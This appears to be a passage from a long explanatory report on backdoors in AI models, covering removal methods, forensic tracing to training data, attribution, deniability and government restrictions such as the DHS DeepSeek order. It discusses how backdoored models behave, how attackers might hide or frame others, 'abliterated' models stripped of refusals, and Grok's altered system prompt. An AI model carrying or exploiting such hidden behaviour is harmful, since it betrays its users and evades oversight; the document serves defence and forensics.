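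Antipov (2026) described three ways to disarm backdoors in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article published on the Russian site SecurityLab on 8 November. The method for the hardest case, in which the defender knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean copy of the model, comes from Li and Kim's paper from March of that year.

Li and Kim compare their method to making a vaccine from several strains of a virus. They make copies of the suspect model in pairs, and train one copy in each pair to have a backdoor that they have chosen. The other copy gets the same clean data and no backdoor. For each pair i they calculate:

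**Δᵢ = weights of the backdoored copy − weights of the clean copy**

Both copies start from the suspect model, so any backdoor it already had largely cancels out, leaving the change from learning the new backdoor. Li and Kim use a different trigger and behaviour for each pair, and look for components that change a lot and in a similar direction every time. They reset these components, then repair the model with light fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples. The reset components made up 3% of the relevant part of the smaller model and 8% of the same part of the larger one.

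The method assumes that an unknown backdoor relies on the same components as the backdoors the defender plants. That was a good assumption for the five attacks Li and Kim tested. In three of the table's four rows, the average attack success rate fell to between 2% and 7%. In the fourth, which covers refusals in the larger model, it was still 26%. Antipov's introduction mentions reductions from almost 100% to 0–10% "in some tests", which is too optimistic for the 26% result.

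Cleaning also restored much of the quality that the model had lost. On a conversation test scored out of 10, the smaller model got 6.3 without a backdoor, 3.5 with one of the backdoors, and 5.7 after cleaning. A buyer would probably have noticed that something was wrong at 3.5. As with the models that Hughes and colleagues examined, the attack was crude, so cleaning may not work against more careful backdoors.

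A defender who also has the original weights can undo only the part of the fine-tuning that the backdoor relied on. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that this cut the backdoor's success rate to 0% in a model that answers questions about pictures.

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) re-tested another method from Antipov's article, which they also attribute to Li and Kim. The method, which edits an adapter's weights directly, suppressed the backdoor behaviour, but brief retraining brought most of it back. That retraining requires triggered examples, and slightly more of it also planted the backdoor in a clean model. The recovery is therefore a limited concern, because an attacker who can retrain the victim's model hardly needs the old backdoor.

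Suppressing a backdoor does not necessarily destroy the evidence of it, and what remains may be more useful to investigators than to attackers. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the intermediate calculations of an agent that had stopped misbehaving.

### Reliability and deniability

Huang and colleagues' backdoored agents carried out the malicious action on nearly every triggered input and almost never without the trigger. An attacker would want this precision, but it also means that an investigator who has one triggered input can demonstrate the backdoor nearly every time.

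The weakest of Li and Kim's backdoors worked about 3% of the time. A user who saw one bad answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. But if attempts are independent, the attacker would need about 23 for an even chance of at least one success (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5), and each would give the victim another copy of the trigger to record.

A backdoor can also become unreliable after it is planted, as the language-switching one did when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Its misbehaviour then looks more like error, and the backdoor is less useful to the attacker. But if someone has kept an earlier checkpoint, an investigator can run the saved inputs on that version, where the backdoor still has its original strength.

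## Tracing a backdoor to whoever planted it

Investigators can often work out which file or stage of training a backdoor in a model's weights came from. Identifying who planted it depends on records that may not exist and mistakes the attacker may not make, so the attacker is partly protected even if somebody finds the backdoor. But governments and customers can act on suspicion alone, which hurts innocent vendors as well as guilty ones.

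### Levels of attribution

Investigators may have to answer four questions about a backdoor:

1. Which file contains it, and at what stage did it enter?
2. Which person or group planted it?
3. Did a sponsor, such as a government, order or pay for the work?
4. Who is legally responsible?

Investigations of ordinary cyberattacks have a similar structure. Mueller cites the security scholar Herb Lin, who distinguishes the machines involved, the people operating them and the party ultimately responsible. Mueller adds that attributions often rely on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever makes them.

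Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. Investigators may learn from log files how an intruder got in, but rarely why. In a hypothetical case, they are 95% sure which file a backdoor came from. Assuming they are right, they are 70% sure who altered the file, and assuming that is right too, 60% sure which government that person worked for. The probability that all three conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40%.

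Rid and Buchanan distrust formulas of this kind because they can conceal a lack of insight. This one also leaves out investigations that start with the sponsor instead of the file. After intruders broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s, US investigators combined technical evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs of suspected buildings, and attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An intelligence agency that intercepts an order to plant a backdoor likewise doesn't need evidence from the weights to identify who planted it. Private companies seldom have such sources, and Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty.

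How hard a government tries to trace a backdoor depends on the damage. If nobody notices any harm, an investigation may never start, so a backdoor is less likely to be traced if its damage is hard to notice, for example if it makes code slightly less secure.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person planted the backdoor. But a customer suing a supplier for breach of contract may only have to show that the model was probably defective. The supplier could lose that case even if a stranger planted the backdoor, so denying having planted it would not be a defence.

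### Clues in code and clues in weights

Malware contains many traces of its development. Researchers became reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying tool Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. Investigators also examine the servers an attacker uses, the hours when the attacker compiled programs, and the language of file names. Rid and Buchanan warn that timing and language are easy to fake.

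An attacker's mistakes are often more useful. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used when asking for technical help, and that request included an email address with his real name. CrowdStrike used registration data to link a hacker's nickname to a named man, then used his online photo album to identify a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

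Weights contain no file names or compilation times, but a neural backdoor can leave comparable clues elsewhere:

| Clue in an implant in code | Nearest equivalent for a neural backdoor | Weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Code reused from earlier malware | Poisoned examples reused from an earlier attack | Investigators need the training data, or a model that reproduces it |
| Build times and file paths | Checkpoint history and training logs | Whoever keeps the records can alter them |
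| Servers that control the malware | A destination for stolen data, or a party that benefits from the behaviour | Many backdoors need no server, and an attacker can choose a misleading one |
| Change log of a software project | Upload history of a dataset or model | The account may be false or stolen |

The larger difference is in what the attacker does after planting the implant. The SolarWinds intruders left investigators far more to study than the XZ attacker did. Someone who puts poisoned text on a website may do nothing more until a model has been trained on it, so they have fewer chances to make a mistake.

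Using the backdoor can create new evidence if someone has to send the trigger, because the victim's logs may record where it came from, such as an account or a web page. Nobody has to send a trigger that already occurs in the victim's work, such as the name of a town. Investigators would then have to ask who gains from the behaviour, which is weak evidence because several parties may gain.

Access can also narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to take the possibility of an insider more seriously when an attack required proprietary knowledge that was hard to get. If a backdoor came from a developer's private post-training data, the suspects are mainly the people and suppliers with access to that data. The list is much longer for a poisoned web page, which almost anybody could have written.

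### Tracing a backdoor to its training data

Researchers have developed ways to find the training examples responsible for a particular output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces this work, called poisoning forensics, to a 2022 paper by Shan and colleagues, *Poison Forensics*. Their method started with a misclassified input and the full training set. It grouped the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tested whether the model would still make the error with a group's influence removed. If so, it discarded that group. Repeating this left a small set of examples that had caused the error.

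Other methods estimate an example's influence from the changes it caused during training. One common measure is:

**influence of example z on output x = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ × ∇L(θₜ, z) · ∇L(θₜ, x)**

Here θₜ is the set of weights at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the size of the training step. Each ∇L is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change with a small change in each weight. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one also reduces the model's error on the other. In a toy model with two weights, suppose the suspicious output has the gradient (3, 1). A poisoned example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, while an ordinary one with the gradient (1, −3) scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0.

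*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several tracing methods on language models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which carried a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision when given a prompt that triggered the backdoor. Random selection would have had 5% precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

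Those conditions make tracing easier, because the investigator already has a triggered prompt and a small dataset that includes the poison. In pre-training, the poisoned share can be far smaller. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a tracing method finds all 250 but also wrongly flags one clean document in 100,000. It would flag about 1,000 clean documents, so only a fifth of the flagged documents would be poisoned. An investigator could still read all of the roughly 1,250 flagged documents and look for the trigger.

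The records needed to trace a backdoor may also be missing. *Beware What You Autocomplete* notes that tracing methods for models trained jointly by several parties typically assume that the gradients were stored during training, and that developers of code-completion models don't store them. An investigator can trace a bad answer to the documents a system retrieved before answering, but a code-completion model that answers from its weights alone has no retrieved documents to examine.

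Attribution is easier in joint training because each participant supplies its own data, so tracing the data can identify the participant it came from. *UTrace* (2024) studies poisoning forensics in this setting. *Beware What You Autocomplete* addresses a harder setting, which anyone investigating a model trained on the web also faces. A successful trace there ends at a page or a dataset entry, and investigators still need registration records or an edit history to find its author.

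Tracing can also clear people of suspicion, since a behaviour that came from ordinary text may not have been planted by anyone. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies tracing to cases where a model becomes less safe after fine-tuning, which can happen when nobody intended any harm.

### An example with four suspects

Suppose a company rents a coding assistant and discovers that it leaves out a security check whenever a request mentions a certain bank. A developer released the base model, and volunteers assembled a public dataset. Someone known only by a username fine-tuned the model on that dataset and uploaded the result, which a hosting service now runs for customers. The suspects are the developer, the volunteers, the uploader, the host and anyone who broke into their systems.

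The company has saved the requests that triggered the behaviour, and it can narrow the list of suspects by running those requests on other versions of the model. Suppose, for example, that it starts with a 50% probability that the uploader is responsible, 30% for a dataset contributor, and 10% each for the developer and the host.

The company first downloads the uploaded model and finds that it leaves out the check too. The host therefore didn't cause the problem by changing its own copy or adding hidden instructions. With the host excluded, the uploader's share rises to 56%.

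The company then runs the base model, which writes sound code. This nearly clears the developer, but fine-tuning might have brought out a behaviour that the base model didn't show. If a base model backdoored by the developer would look normal in this test 5% of the time, the developer's share falls to 0.6% and the uploader's rises to 62%.

Finally, the company fine-tunes the base model on the public dataset, and the backdoor doesn't appear. The company doesn't know the uploader's exact settings, so suppose the test would miss a backdoor from the dataset or the base model 20% of the time. The uploader's share is now about 89% and the dataset contributor's about 11%.

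These results are strong enough to justify investigating the uploader, but the uploader is only a username, and the remaining evidence is in other people's records:

| Record | Who holds it | Whom it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file in use and any added instructions | Host | The host, if both match what it claims to run |
| Checkpoints and training logs of the base model | Developer | The developer's staff, if the behaviour never appears and the records are complete |
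| Change history of the dataset | Site that stores it | Contributors whose entries had no influence on the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning script, data and random settings | Uploader | The uploader, if rerunning them with only the public data produces the backdoor |
| Login, email and payment records | Site that stores the model | The account's owner, if the records show that an intruder uploaded the file |

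Many uploaders are hard to identify, including the people behind most of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are edited to remove refusals. The simplest form of this edit involves no random training, so if the uploader discloses the method and settings, an investigator can repeat the edit on the original model and compare the results. Any substantial difference needs an explanation other than the disclosed edit, much as a mismatch needs explaining when programmers rebuild software from source.

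Someone who uploads a backdoored model from a throwaway account and discloses nothing may never be found. This anonymity comes from the site's account rules, so someone uploading a malicious software package could have it too.

### Framing an innocent party

Besides hiding, an attacker can direct suspicion at somebody else. Edwards (2017) observes that people can fake identities, disguise attacks as accidents or incompetence, and copy, alter or delete digital records. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony, some experts were sceptical until the FBI provided more evidence.

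A backdoor's apparent beneficiary is an especially poor clue. Suppose investigators think it ten times as likely that a vendor planted a backdoor as that a rival did so to frame the vendor. They then find that the backdoor sends files to the vendor's own cloud. A careful vendor might leave such an obvious clue only 10% of the time, while a rival trying to frame it would always do so:

**new odds = 10 × 0.1 / 1 = 1**

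The two explanations are now equally likely. A guilty vendor could use its own cloud, hoping that investigators would reason this way. The same clue would be stronger evidence against a careless vendor, so its value depends on what investigators know about the suspect.

Clues that are hard to fake deserve more weight. A secret key that nobody else could have computed, like the one Bogdanov and colleagues describe, is better evidence than an address anyone could type. Old checkpoints are also useful if an independent party can confirm when the developer made them.

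### Signatures, training records and proofs

A developer can protect a model from later tampering by signing it. The developer computes a hash of the files and combines it with a private key:

**signature = Sign(private key, hash of the files)**

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the developer's key signed those files. The model could still contain a backdoor, as SolarWinds' signed updates did.

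Signing helps with attribution, because a backdoor in a correctly signed model must have been there when the developer signed it, unless somebody stole the key. A developer can use the signature to disown altered copies, but it also prevents a dishonest developer from blaming a backdoor in the signed model on somebody tampering with the download.

A provenance record covers more of the model's history. It might list the hashes of the base model, the datasets and the training code, with the dates and the people who approved each change. The developer could still write a false record, but publishing checkpoint hashes during training would make the history hard to rewrite later. Such a record would have settled several of the questions in the coding-assistant example.

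Some proposed proofs of training let a verifier repeat part of the work. The trainer saves regular checkpoints, which divide the run into segments, and commits to the data used in each segment. The verifier picks some segments at random, reruns the training and checks that the results match, allowing for small differences between machines. If the verifier reruns 50 of 1,000 segments, it has about a 93% chance of catching at least one false segment when the trainer has falsified 50, but only a 5% chance when the trainer has falsified one.

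A verifier who reran every segment would still not know whether the model was clean. If the declared data contains poisoned examples, honest training on that data teaches the model the backdoor, and the proof is still valid. Given a valid proof, investigators would look for the culprit among the people who supplied or selected the data.

Written instructions are much easier to investigate than weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Under the change, Grok was to give a specific response on a political topic.

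Because xAI's staff could read the altered text, they could connect it to the behaviour within about a day, and nobody needed to ask whether the behaviour was an artefact of training. If somebody had trained the same behaviour into the weights, the staff would have had to compare checkpoints and search the training data. The readable text also made it very difficult to deny that the change was intentional. But the public learned little about who made it, because the company's statement did not name the person responsible, and outsiders had to trust its account that the change was unauthorised.

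### Denials that nobody believes

A government may not need its denial to be convincing. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) distinguishes between whether a state's role in a covert operation is apparent and whether the state acknowledges it. British officials made a similar distinction in 1964. In an "untraceable" operation, Britain's role would "at best" not be suspected and "at worst" could not be proved. In a "deniable" one, there might be reasonable evidence of British involvement, but ministers would still consider a denial politically feasible.

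Cormac and Aldrich argue that such denials can help both sides avoid escalation. In February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a possible crisis. Open secrecy can also send a message. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor could deter Iran only if Iran didn't believe Israel's denials.

De Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, applies the idea to recent Russian operations, at a time when attribution has improved. Better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response. But the Kremlin has exploited the ambiguity of physical attacks that others can attribute to it but that it does not acknowledge, so successful attribution doesn't guarantee a penalty.

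A state that planted a neural backdoor might benefit in the same way. Its victim could be fairly sure who was responsible and still prefer to respond quietly rather than confront it in public. An unconvincing denial would not protect the backdoor, however, because the victim could stop using the model. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that ambiguity can raise tension over time and lead people to see plots everywhere, which makes covert action harder to control.

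Deniability protects a company that sells models less than it protects a state, because the company needs customers to trust it. An unconvincing denial might keep its managers out of prison, but it would do little to protect its sales.

### Restrictions without proof

Buyers don't have to establish who planted a backdoor, or even that there is one, before they stop using a model. Switching makes financial sense when:

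**P(backdoor) × expected damage > cost of switching**

If a buyer estimates a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor that would cause $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $500,000. It is then reasonable to pay $200,000 to switch, even though the model is 99% likely to be clean.

The US government has acted against DeepSeek without publicly proving a backdoor. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated 24 July 2026 and published in the Federal Register on 20 October. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with third-party products built on them. Agencies can request exceptions with a "compelling justification". The order doesn't apply to national security systems, and The Korea Times'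 *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

Most of the stated reasons concern data. The order says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts could reveal sensitive information. Its only statement about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which describes a risk and does not attribute a backdoor to anyone.

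The law behind the DeepSeek order doesn't require public proof. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews public and non-public information before recommending an exclusion, and that companies have limited recourse. The first order under the law, issued in 2025, concerned the software company Acronis and included no justification, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. The DeepSeek order does list its reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether secret evidence strengthened the case.

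Other governments had acted earlier. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, citing data collection and possible leaks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and proposed bans on government devices in Georgia and Kansas.

Supporters of such restrictions can argue that governments shouldn't have to wait for proof they may never get. No available test can show that a large model is free of backdoors, its developer may withhold the training records, and a government can usually buy something else. After the Qwen incident, Cohere, which sells competing models, asked governments to clarify their restrictions on Chinese AI.

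The case against the order starts with the difference between a company's app and its open weights. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, with no outside connections, doesn't send its prompts to China. That removes most of the order's concerns about data and leaves the concern about the weights, which is unproven and could apply to a model from any country. Bot Mutiny reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". China has an obvious interest in saying so, but restrictions based on a vendor's nationality do risk punishing innocent companies while missing anonymous uploaders.

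The order is also hard to enforce without provenance records. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. A supplier may have fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights, renamed the result and sold it as part of a larger product. An agency would need to know where the weights came from to tell whether the order applies.

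Restrictions without proof reduce the number of important systems in which a backdoor could work, but they don't necessarily deter anybody from planting one. Deterrence depends on the difference between what happens to guilty and innocent vendors:

**extra penalty = expected loss if the vendor plants a backdoor − expected loss if it does not**

The threat of losing government customers gives a vendor no reason to keep its models free of backdoors if it will lose those customers anyway. DeepSeek can still lose private customers over a proven backdoor, so it still has some incentive to avoid one. A government could strengthen this incentive by saying what evidence would lift a ban, such as training records and checkpoints that independent investigators could examine.
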